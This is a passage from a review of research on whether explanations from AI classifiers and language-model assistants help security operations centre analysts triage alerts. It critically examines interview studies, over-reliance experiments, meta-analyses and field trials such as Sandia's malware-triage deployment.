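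Much of what analysts asked for is new evidence about the event rather than an explanation of the classifier. A match with a list of malicious domains, for example, would help even an analyst who had no classifier. Researchers who add such evidence to an explanation should therefore also give it to the control group.

### How much detail, and for whom

Rastogi and colleagues report different preferences for each tier:

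| Role | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|
| Tier 1, triage | A short summary, matching indicators and a recommended action |
| Tier 2, investigation | An account that links alerts across systems and stages of an attack |
| Tier 3, threat hunting | The model's internals, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time |

This fits the work each tier does, but the evidence is thin. Only four interviewees were in Tier 3, and the paper doesn't report how many people in each tier expressed each preference. Experience also mattered. Several participants with at least three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers. One said a dashboard could talk to junior staff "like another colleague".

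Participants in Eriksson and Grov's study wanted more information about the model, while those in Rastogi and colleagues' study mostly wanted less. Timing may explain the difference. An analyst deciding whether to rely on a new classifier needs to know what data it learned from and how often it is wrong. An analyst who already knows this doesn't need to read it again with every alert, and it would interfere with triage. A SOC could put general information about the classifier in training material and use the alert screen only for information about the event.

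Rastogi and colleagues summarise their view of detail in a "trust-explainability curve". According to the curve, analysts trust an AI little when it gives no explanation and most when the explanation is moderately detailed, and they lose trust when there is too much detail. The researchers sorted interview remarks by level of detail, gave each one a trust score and averaged the scores. The paper includes 20 of these remarks, two from each of ten analysts. Their scores give the following averages:

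| Level of detail | Remarks | Average trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

In the published remarks, trust rises consistently with the level of detail. Each of the ten analysts made two remarks about different levels of detail, and the one about more detail always has the higher score. The researchers left out some remarks to save space, and those might show a fall in trust, but the published data contradict the curve.

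The scores are also hard to interpret. Praise for a list of immediate actions counts as "medium" detail in some remarks and "high" in others, and one of the "low" remarks is a complaint about generic answers from chatbots. The scores may show only that people trust what they find useful. Nobody compared the same alert at three levels of detail, and the curve isn't based on any decisions.

Too much detail in an explanation may be a problem. Several interviewees said they would skip parts of a crowded display, and ContextBuddy's participants judged alerts more accurately when they saw fewer features. To find the best amount, researchers would need to randomly vary how much detail analysts see and measure their decisions, ideally with analysts from every tier.

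### Trading accuracy for an explanation

Rastogi and colleagues also conclude that participants would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This would matter to anyone choosing between two classifiers, but they support it with only one analyst's remark. The analyst thought extra information with "60%" accuracy could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to use it.

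The remark is about extra information, not the classifier's predictions, and it leaves out the consequences of wrong information. Suppose correct information saves two minutes and wrong information wastes five. At 60% accuracy, the average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 minutes, a loss of 48 seconds per alert. At that accuracy, the information saves time on average only if wrong information wastes less than 1.5 times as much time as correct information saves. This calculation excludes the harm from any attack that the information leads an analyst to dismiss. Without feedback on past decisions, analysts would also find it difficult to learn when to ignore the information.

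Eriksson and Grov suggest that a model with more false alarms might sometimes be preferable if its alerts are easier to understand. This could be true. If explanations cut the time per alert from three minutes to two, a team could handle 50% more alerts in the same time. But analysts would have to become that much faster without missing more attacks, and the participants in Eriksson and Grov's study didn't expect to save any time.

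Mink and colleagues' participants were much less willing to tolerate false alarms than missed attacks, partly because they expected other tools to catch some of the attacks a classifier missed. One manager said that customers frustrated with a tool would "immediately throw it out". Ten participants named usability as a factor in choosing a tool, the same number as named correct classification. Even so, these interviews suggest that a good explanation would not make up for too many false alarms.

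### Ratings from small groups of experts

In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh recruited nine experts to evaluate a classifier and its LIME explanations. Three were academics, three were machine-learning engineers with experience of online competitions, two were frequent contributors to the programming forum Stack Overflow, and one was a cybersecurity engineer. The group therefore knew a lot about machine learning, but the paper identifies none of them as a SOC analyst.

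| Statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| "I can trust the model from the explanations given" | 6 yes, 3 no |
| "The explanation of how the model works is sufficiently complete" | 4 yes, 3 partially, 2 no |
| "I can count on it to be correct all the time" | 5 positive, 3 uncertain |
| Willingness to use the model for decisions | 5 might use it, 3 unsure, 1 would not |

Durojaye and Naiseh conclude that the experts found the model explainable and trustworthy, but that the explanations need work. The ratings are hard to accept at face value because they count agreement with the third statement as a success, when it was a sign of too much trust. A well-informed expert should have disagreed with that statement, since no classifier is correct all the time and this one was right about 99% of the time on its test data.

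Durojaye and Naiseh wanted to learn whether explanations help analysts detect attacks and notice the tool's errors. They could not determine this from their evaluation, because the nine experts gave opinions about the model instead of judging alerts.

For *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, 15 Bangladeshi cybersecurity specialists worked through a case study with a system that used SHAP. They then rated its trustworthiness, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The paper charts their answers, but its discussion concentrates on Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.90 for trust, 0.90 for reliability and 0.60 for usability. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions. For *k* questions, it is

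α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

Alpha can be high even when many ratings are low. If seven specialists had answered every trust question with 1 and the other eight had answered every one with 5, alpha would be 1.0 even though nearly half the group had no trust in the system. The 0.90 is evidence that the trust questions measured something in common, but not that anyone trusted the explanations.

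The researchers also ran into software errors while calculating SHAP values and had to switch methods in some cases. If participants had seen any faulty values, their questionnaire answers would not have shown it, because they had no correct values for comparison.

*PROVEX* (2025) presents a system for "Enhancing SOC Analyst Trust", but the evidence that its explanations are useful comes from the researchers' own analysis and their peers. The system does connect events, which Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees asked for. In one example, a web server starts a command shell, which reads a file of user accounts and then contacts an outside address. This format would be worth testing with analysts.

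### Why a popular explanation may not improve decisions

Analysts can be wrong in interviews about what they would use, because they have time to imagine a careful investigation and don't have a queue of alerts to work through, as they would on shift. At Sandia National Laboratories, for example, a security team made little use of the explanations available to it.

An analyst may also like an explanation for reasons other than accuracy. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, describe how explanations draw attention from the original signal to the explanation itself. Analysts then have to judge the explanation as well, so it shifts their mental work rather than removing it. They also found that the prospect of scrutiny influenced when analysts overrode the AI. A written reason helps an analyst defend a decision to a manager, even if the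 decision is wrong.

The qualities that analysts ask for can make a mistake more convincing. Rastogi and colleagues give an example of the kind of explanation they recommend, based on three log entries from one machine. Someone failed to log in as "admin". Fifty-one seconds later, the admin user switched to the root account, which has full control of the machine. About a minute after that, the program netcat connected to an outside address.

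The recommended explanation describes "initial brute-force access" followed by a takeover of the root account and possible data theft. It is short, connects the events and refers to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. But a single failed login is not a brute-force attack, and the log contains no successful login. An administrator may have mistyped a password. The explanation also cites a technique for the Windows command shell, although the log entries come from a Unix-like system. The outside connection still deserves a check, but an analyst who accepted this explanation could spend the first hour looking for password guessing that never happened.

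Participants in Rajhans's experiment called the written reasons "fast and readable", but several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose. They praised counterfactuals as a way to test the AI's logic against their own. The popular layered format also had the highest accuracy in that experiment, so preferences and performance can agree. In the ContextBuddy study, however, Singh and colleagues recorded the highest trust in one of the two conditions with the lowest accuracy.

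Rastogi and colleagues report a small comparison of their approach, CORTEX, with basic explanations. Analysts triaged ten alerts, and CORTEX reduced the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and workload by 18%. They don't report how many analysts took part, whether the analysts used the two interfaces in the same order, or how many alerts the analysts judged correctly. The faster triage could therefore have come from practice or less careful work.

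The comparison also includes a measure called "trust accuracy", which rose from 64% to 82%. It measures how often analysts' trust matched the model's confidence, whether or not the model was right, so an analyst who fully trusted a confident but wrong prediction would have raised the score.

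## When explanations lead people to the wrong answer

An explanation that makes a prediction more convincing helps analysts when the prediction is right and harms them when it is wrong. Explanations can cause harm by giving plausible reasons for a wrong prediction, by giving irrelevant reasons that take time to reject, by prompting readers to infer more than is stated, or by raising trust without adding information. Researchers have run experiments on all four, mostly outside security.

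### When more agreement lowers accuracy

Suppose alerts have only two classes, attack and harmless, so an analyst who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. Suppose also that an explanation makes analysts agree more often with both correct and wrong predictions, but the increase is larger for wrong ones.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right predictions | 85% | 95% |
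| Agreement with wrong predictions | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the classifier is right on 80 of 100 alerts | 78% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the classifier is right on 50 of 100 alerts | 67.5% | 57.5% |

When the classifier is right on 80 alerts, analysts who see only the prediction accept 68 of the right predictions and reject 10 of the wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. With the explanation, they accept 76 of the right predictions and reject 4 of the wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions.

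Accuracy rises by two points, but analysts now catch only 4 of the classifier's 20 mistakes instead of 10. They also wrongly overrule it on 4 alerts, so their accuracy is the same as the classifier's alone. If the six extra mistakes they accept are attacks that the classifier labeled harmless, the SOC is probably worse off.

The explanation raises accuracy by 10 points when the classifier's prediction is right and lowers it by 30 points when the prediction is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the classifier is right more than 75% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about accepting less accurate output for a better explanation, which Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees would supposedly do.

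### Plausible reasons for a wrong prediction

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, gave 162 participants advice from a program that guessed at random. In tasks unrelated to security, participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers chose cases without obvious answers, in which the program was right exactly half the time.

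An algorithm then searched the data for evidence to support each guess. One explanation stated that 86.36% of people with similar values also had a low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the guess, the algorithm usually produced a counterfactual instead. The information came from real data but was unrelated to how the program made its predictions.

Participants first gave their own answer and confidence, then saw the program's prediction, with or without an explanation, and could change their answer. In the 473 cases where they had disagreed with the program, explanations roughly doubled the odds that they switched to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). Explanations also raised confidence in the final answer (odds ratio 2.06). Participants who could classify better than chance would have been most accurate if they had ignored the program.

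Faithful explanations can mislead people too. In Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert's *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. Some saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier, some on random words, and some saw only the prediction. The analysis covered 286 people.

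When the classifier was 97% accurate, participants shown faithful highlights switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the cases where this was possible. The rate was 17% with random highlights and 6% with no highlights. These percentages are imprecise because the classifier was so rarely wrong that each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake. When the classifier was 76% accurate, the rate was between 11% and 13% in all three groups.

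Participants who saw faithful highlights from the more accurate classifier did not report more trust in it than the group without highlights did (2.7 compared with 3.0). A trust questionnaire would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Written explanations may be particularly risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

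### Sandia's experiment with spam

In *Sage Advice?* (2021), Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied a task closer to alert triage. They recruited 200 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each person used 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contained a link or implied urgency, to judge whether each of 80 emails was spam.

Participants always saw the classifier's prediction, either alone as a control or with the SHAP importance of three or seven features, shown as a graph or a table. The classifier was right about 88% of the time for half the participants and 50% of the time for the other half.

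Participants did better with the more accurate classifier, but explanations did not significantly change their overall accuracy. They were slower with the seven-feature table than with the prediction alone. But when the classifier let spam through, they agreed with its mistake more often if they saw more features, especially in the 88% group. In intrusion detection, the equivalent would be an attack that the classifier labels as benign.

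Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues later wrote in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* that participants in the experiment "often agreed with the AI outputs" whatever the explanation, and that the number of features was not a significant factor. Their summary fits the overall result but leaves out the effect on missed spam.

That effect needs confirmation because each person in the 88% group saw only one missed spam email per display, and the researchers found the pattern in one of several analyses. The mistakes were also artificial. Stites and colleagues took emails that the classifier had labelled correctly, reversed the prediction and kept the original importance values. With a real mistake, the importance values would usually have fitted the wrong prediction better, so people might have found it even more convincing.

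### Irrelevant reasons that take time to reject

An analyst who eventually rejects a bad explanation still has to read it. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) measured this burden with alerts about open-source software. Developers sometimes fix a security flaw without announcing it, so users don't know they need to update. The paper's tool predicts whether a code change is such a fix and describes the supposed flaw, its cause, how an attacker could exploit it and what damage could result.

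Ten students with one to three years' experience as developers or testers judged six code changes. The tool predicted that all six were security fixes, but two were not. Five students saw only the predictions, and the other five also saw the descriptions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on true alerts | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Average time on true alerts | 127 seconds | 106 seconds |
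| Correct on false alerts | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time on false alerts | 139 seconds | 148 seconds |

Participants with explanations did better on true alerts. On false alerts they took longer and gave only one more correct answer, which Sun and colleagues treat as no improvement. Screen recordings suggested that descriptions unrelated to the code confused participants, and that they needed extra time to reject the prediction.

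At these average times, explanations would save time overall only if more than about 30% of alerts were true, and many security operations centers have a much lower share. But none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The time saved on true alerts also depends on one alert about a database attack, which took an average of 59 seconds with explanations and 169 seconds without. On the other three true alerts, the group with explanations was slower on average.

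The descriptions help explain the result. Five of the six, including one for a false alert, gave nearly the same cause, a failure to check users' input properly. The text generator was trained on real security fixes, so it described a flaw even when there was none, and such text cannot help anyone tell true alerts from false ones. ContextBuddy's selected features, which helped most with false positives, came with evidence for other classes that participants could use to reject the prediction.

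### Reading more into an explanation than it states

An accurate explanation can still leave a reader with a false belief. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), a study outside security, tested 200 online participants on what explanations do and do not reveal. Its two models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, were simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused the participants' errors.

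Participants saw four kinds of explanation: the model's structure, a plot of which inputs lead to which class, a counterfactual, and the importance of each feature. For each, they judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

People understood feature importance and the plots best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation did not answer the question. Analysts' sense that they have understood a chart is therefore a poor guide to whether they have read it correctly.

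The illustrative explanations of alert 640 could cause the same problem. The counterfactual changed only the payload size, so a reader might conclude that payload size was the main reason for the prediction, although the packet rate had a much larger attribution. Someone who saw the bars instead might conclude that a normal packet rate would have cleared the alert, but the bars do not show that.

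Xuan and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions. An analyst who sees packet rate listed first in three explanations might assume that the classifier always relies on it, and miss a different kind of mistake on the fourth alert.

The participants judged statements about explanations rather than the predictions themselves, so it is unclear how often such misreadings cause wrong decisions. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. A line such as "These values do not show what would clear the alert" would be easy to add, although busy analysts might ignore it.

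### Trust without information

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that contained no information about the AI's reasoning. Eighty participants guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI that the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

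Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. Nobody pointed out the contradiction. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed the questionnaire and the difference was not statistically significant.

The explanations didn't make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Participants in both groups, with and without explanations, switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs. Seven people with explanations and ten without switched at least once.

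Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence of unearned trust, since explanations multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 2.68. Its participants also switched more often, perhaps because the task was harder to judge. Most people can stick to their own opinions about songs, but few have any about the concentration of solids in drinking water. For a beginner, the statistics of an encrypted network flow are probably more like the water data.

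Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, found that feature-based explanations had opposing effects in an experiment in which 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help. The explanations directly reduced harmful use of the AI's advice. But they also made participants see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both perceptions were associated with more over-reliance. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not these perceptions, so the evidence for the two mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that explanations changed behaviour.

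### What the newest reviews found

Early reviews were inconclusive about whether explanations help. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) examined 97 user studies and found mixed effects on trust, usability and objective understanding, though explanations tended to make people feel that they understood the model better.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers and showed each kind of support to a separate group of people. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.10 would be 1.5 points if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points.

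| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, compared with prediction only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With that standard deviation, an AI prediction with an explanation would raise accuracy by about 8 points over working unaided, but the explanation would add only about 1 point for people who already had the prediction. Even 1 point may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

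Explanations can substantially affect decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is small. In the two-class example, if the classifier were right 75% of the time, the average effect would be exactly zero, even though the explanation cut the share of the classifier's mistakes that analysts caught from 50% to 20%.

In a meta-analysis, Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. This makes the large differences between formats in Rajhans's experiment more surprising, although Haag did not cover every format Rajhans tested.

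The amount of new information in an explanation may matter more than its type. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but they helped little in judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they gave people almost no useful new information.

Telling people the right answer after each case may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. In a May 2026 version of the paper, they report that teams with explanations but no such feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to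 0.48.

The negative figure comes from a comparison with the better partner, not with a team that had no explanations, so it does not show that explanations made people worse. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between studies might explain the result. Still, people plausibly need to see an AI's mistakes to learn when its reasons are unreliable. A SOC could mix old alerts with known answers into the queue and reveal each answer after the analyst decides, though this would take some of the analysts' time.

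### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that encourage them to weigh the evidence themselves. Asking analysts to decide before they see the prediction is the second kind. It gives them a chance to notice evidence that a persuasive explanation might lead them to overlook.

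All of Sadeghi and colleagues' participants gave their own answer before seeing the random program's, and many still followed the program. Among those with no confidence in their first answer, about 87% switched to the program's answer when it came with an explanation, compared with 71% when it did not. Among confident participants, about 14% switched with an explanation and 10% without one. Deciding first may therefore protect people least when they are unsure.

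Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 11% of the time. The researchers suggest that committing to an answer may have made people more attached to it. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much difference deciding first made.

A related method, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think before they can use advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that gave participants recommendations and explanations only on request or after a wait. This reduced over-reliance but did not improve performance compared with ordinary explanations.

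The two-class example shows how both could be true. Suppose a delay brought analysts' agreement with the classifier back down from 95% to 85% for right predictions and from 80% to 50% for wrong ones. If the classifier was right 80% of the time, analysts' accuracy would fall from 80% to 78%, but in every 100 predictions they would catch 10 of the 20 mistakes instead of 4. A SOC mainly worried about missed attacks might accept the slightly lower accuracy.

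Having analysts judge alerts before they see the AI's answer also takes time. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants spent about two minutes judging ten songs alone and another three reviewing them with the AI. An analyst with a long queue cannot judge every alert twice. The SOC could require a first decision only when the classifier is uncertain, but then analysts would have no extra protection against its confident mistakes.

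### Evidence for and against each class

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which does not have to recommend an answer. The tool helps people rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against any option they want to examine. For alert 640, it could set aside probing as very unlikely. An analyst who asked about background traffic would see that payload size supported it and packet rate counted against it, without first reading that the classifier had chosen brute force.

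Le and colleagues ran an experiment outside security in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), asking people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Participants who saw evidence for and against each option estimated probabilities better than those who saw a recommendation or an explanation without the recommendation itself. They also relied less on wrong advice than the recommendation group and took a similar amount of time.

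Kornowicz found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The experiment compared five groups:

- no help
- a recommendation only
- evidence for and against, always visible
- a recommendation with that evidence
- evidence for and against, available through two buttons

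The last group came closest to Miller's proposal, but participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Le and colleagues used only six features and displayed some evidence from the start, which may explain why their participants benefited more from it. Kornowicz's result is weak evidence that the method doesn't work, since each person made only four estimates.

ContextBuddy's display resembled evaluative AI, but no condition included a recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether leaving it out helped.

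The method would be hard to use with many classes and features. A full SHAP explanation of one flow can contain hundreds of numbers, and an analyst who examined only the most obvious class could miss the evidence for another. Hiding the prediction can also lead to more mistakes. If a classifier is right 99% of the time and an analyst working from the evidence is right 90% of the time, the analyst would make ten times as many mistakes.

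## What happened when a security team was given explanations

In a trial by Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, analysts in a working SOC mostly ignored the explanations they were offered. Laboratory studies can avoid this by putting an explanation in front of every participant. The trial's classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs embedded in documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. Because the trial concerned malware triage rather than network flows, its results are only indirect evidence about intrusion alerts.

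### The Sandia trial

Eleven analysts took weekly turns as the main incident handler. They worked mainly in an incident tracking system, where they read alerts and recorded their conclusions. A second program, the object scanning system, extracted information from suspicious files. An analyst decided whether to promote each alert to an "event" that needed further action.

The researchers added a chart to the scanning system showing the ten features with the largest SHAP values. Red bars pointed towards "malicious" and green bars towards "benign". The system already had an older explanation with a less convenient layout, so the trial compared a new explanation with an old one and had no control condition in which analysts saw only the prediction.

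Software recorded analysts' clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst agreed with the classifier | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Median time an event stayed open | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |

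The third row leaves out an event that the classifier called uncertain. The medians were calculated from the published list of events and leave out one event that was still open. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a 16-item questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one analyst completed it.

### How far 17 events can go

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts made little use of the explanations and that the explanations did not make their decisions more accurate. The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable, since analysts left the explanation closed in most events in both periods, and the new chart did not noticeably change that. However, the estimate of how often they opened it is very imprecise, because two openings in eight events are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 65%.

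The analysis also covers only promoted events. The paper does not report how often analysts opened an explanation for the other 2,817 alerts, so the results do not show whether the charts helped analysts dismiss false alarms quickly.

The conclusion about accuracy is much weaker. The data show no improvement, but they could not have shown one, because the study recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier rather than whether they were right. Agreement was also 100% before analysts received the new chart, so it could not rise.

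The times that events stayed open are no more informative. For events in which an analyst opened the explanation, the average rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day. The median for all closed events fell, but the new chart can hardly explain that, because analysts opened it in only two of the later events.

At 17 events in 79 days, the same trial would have had to run for about two and a half years to collect 200. A better trial would also analyse dismissed alerts, or include files whose correct labels the researchers already knew.

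The questionnaire cannot fill the gap either. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same trial, describes the explanations in its abstract as "increasing trust", although only one analyst had answered it by then. The evidence supports only the 2022 paper's weaker statement that the tools were "intended to increase trust".

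### Why analysts left the explanation closed

The classifier's prediction appeared in the incident tracking system, beside most of the other information analysts needed. To see the explanation, they had to switch to the scanning system and expand a menu. The researchers expected the extra steps to discourage analysts, so they made the new feature more visible and held a one-day training. Some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training.

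The placement of the explanations was probably only part of the problem. The log records only one later event in which nobody opened the scanning system. In five of the other seven, analysts apparently had it open but did not expand the explanation.

The analysts had other evidence that was easier to use than the explanations. They could inspect the suspicious file or consult displays that developers had built from analysts' feedback. The classifier was also only one of several detectors, and following the same manual steps for every alert may have helped analysts stay consistent.

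The alerts that reached analysts were usually hard to classify, because automatic tools had already dealt with easily recognised malware. In many of these cases, accurate detectors contradicted each other. A SHAP chart explains one detector's prediction, but the analyst needs to know which detector is right. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding why the classifier made its prediction would help with triage, but they now call this "a false premise".

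The features were also hard to interpret. One was called "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things. The chart did not show which part of the PDF had triggered it, so an analyst had to go back to the file to check.

Another problem was that the chart showed only ten of the classifier's hundreds of features. Suppose those ten push the score towards "malicious" by a total of 0.30, while 200 hidden features each push it towards "benign" by 0.001. The hidden features cancel two-thirds of the visible push, but the analyst sees only red bars. The chart gave neither the totals for each side nor the classifier's confidence, so analysts could mistake a close call for a clear one.

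Finally, the researchers suggest that analysts already trusted the classifier and saw no need to question it. Analysts agreed with 15 of its 16 definite predictions, but they may have reached the same conclusions independently. According to the 2021 report, the analysts used other tools to check the classifier's output. They also promoted 11 files that the classifier had called benign, so they were evidently willing to investigate a file further regardless of the prediction.

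The trial can't show which of these causes mattered most. Moving the chart into the incident tracking system for a random half of alerts would test the effect of placement. The results might also differ for network traffic, because analysts often can't read an encrypted flow the way they can open a PDF, so they would have less evidence to consider besides the explanation.

### The people who maintained the classifier

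The tool did interest the people who trained and monitored the classifier, most of whom did not triage alerts. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them for an hour each. The interviewees' work involved finding wrong predictions, establishing the right answers, and deciding which files to add to the training data. An explanation is more directly useful for that work than for triage, because someone repairing a classifier needs to know which features caused its errors.

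Even the maintainers found the chart incomplete. All three wanted a measure of the classifier's confidence. Other requests included definitions of the features, similar past files, and a small graph showing whether a feature's value was unusual. The interviews are evidence of interest in the chart, but the study did not measure whether it helped anyone improve the classifier.

The interviews also showed a possible problem with feedback. The main maintainer trusted analysts' decisions more than the classifier's, but analysts tended to agree with the classifier. If an analyst accepts a wrong prediction and a maintainer uses that decision as a training label, the classifier learns its mistake as the correct answer. The maintainers sometimes repeated an analysis themselves, which would reduce this risk.

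### Asking a language model what a command does

Analysts at the security company eSentire voluntarily used GPT-4 to get a different kind of explanation, although it ran in a separate browser window and had no access to the SOC's systems. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to the model between May 2023 and March 2024. Use rose from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, and the number of monthly users rose from 4 to 25.

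About 31% of the queries were about commands, often "what does this do?", and another 22% were requests for help with writing. This may explain why a separate window was less of an obstacle than at Sandia. Analysts who can't read an obscure command need an answer before continuing, but they can finish an investigation without knowing why a classifier made its prediction.

Use of the model varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 fell into the group that used it least. Thirteen stopped after a month or two, mostly without visible frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. All 45 had volunteered, so a typical team might use such a tool less.

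Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers infer that analysts preferred evidence and wanted to make decisions themselves. That is plausible, but analysts also had little reason to ask the model for a verdict, because it lacked most of the evidence. Company rules barred them from submitting confidential data, and the model could not look up the rest of an incident.

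Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking for them. Replies about commands often included descriptions of suspicious behaviour. One described a command as an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password, which comes close to calling it an attack. The 4% therefore measures what analysts asked for, not how much the model influenced their decisions. The study did not measure the speed or accuracy of those decisions, as Ndichu and colleagues also note in their survey.

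### Fitting a tool to the work

A tool that meets a real need can still fail if it adds work. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe six months that two researchers spent with a multinational company's security team, building language-model tools for tasks such as writing database searches and working out the cause of an incident.

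The first search tool relied mostly on examples from a vendor's website. It could not accept the details of an alert, so it filled searches with generic or invented values that analysts had to correct. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The researchers then added a separate box for logs and asked analysts for examples from real investigations. Use of the tool increased after these changes.

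Another tool, for finding computers missing from the security platform, still required manual copying because the researchers never got approval to connect it to internal data. A SOC's rules can determine how a tool fits into the workflow as much as its designers do.

Hahn and colleagues report no usage counts or accuracy measures, and they evaluated tools they had built themselves. Their account is most useful for showing how an apparently small inconvenience can make a tool unhelpful.

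### An assistant that gathers evidence and drafts the report

The most detailed record of decisions comes from a university SOC. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called the Companion. It reads an alert ticket, searches logs, checks the reputation of addresses, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Two of the researchers worked in the SOC as analysts for 14 months. The study covers 108 tickets from six other analysts between late April and July 2026.

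At first, the Companion described its findings only in text, and analysts were reluctant to accept them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Analysts used the Companion for only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. A separate program captured the screenshots, so the language model could not have made them up. Analysts normally put such screenshots in their own reports.

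Use of the Companion grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Adding screenshots probably helped, but analysts were also learning to use the Companion and writing their own instructions for it, and the researchers later improved its report layout. Only three tickets date from before the screenshots, too few to separate these effects.

Analysts kept at least part of the draft's text in 91% of tickets, its recommendation in 69% and its verdict in 67%. The published counts imply the following decisions:

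| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

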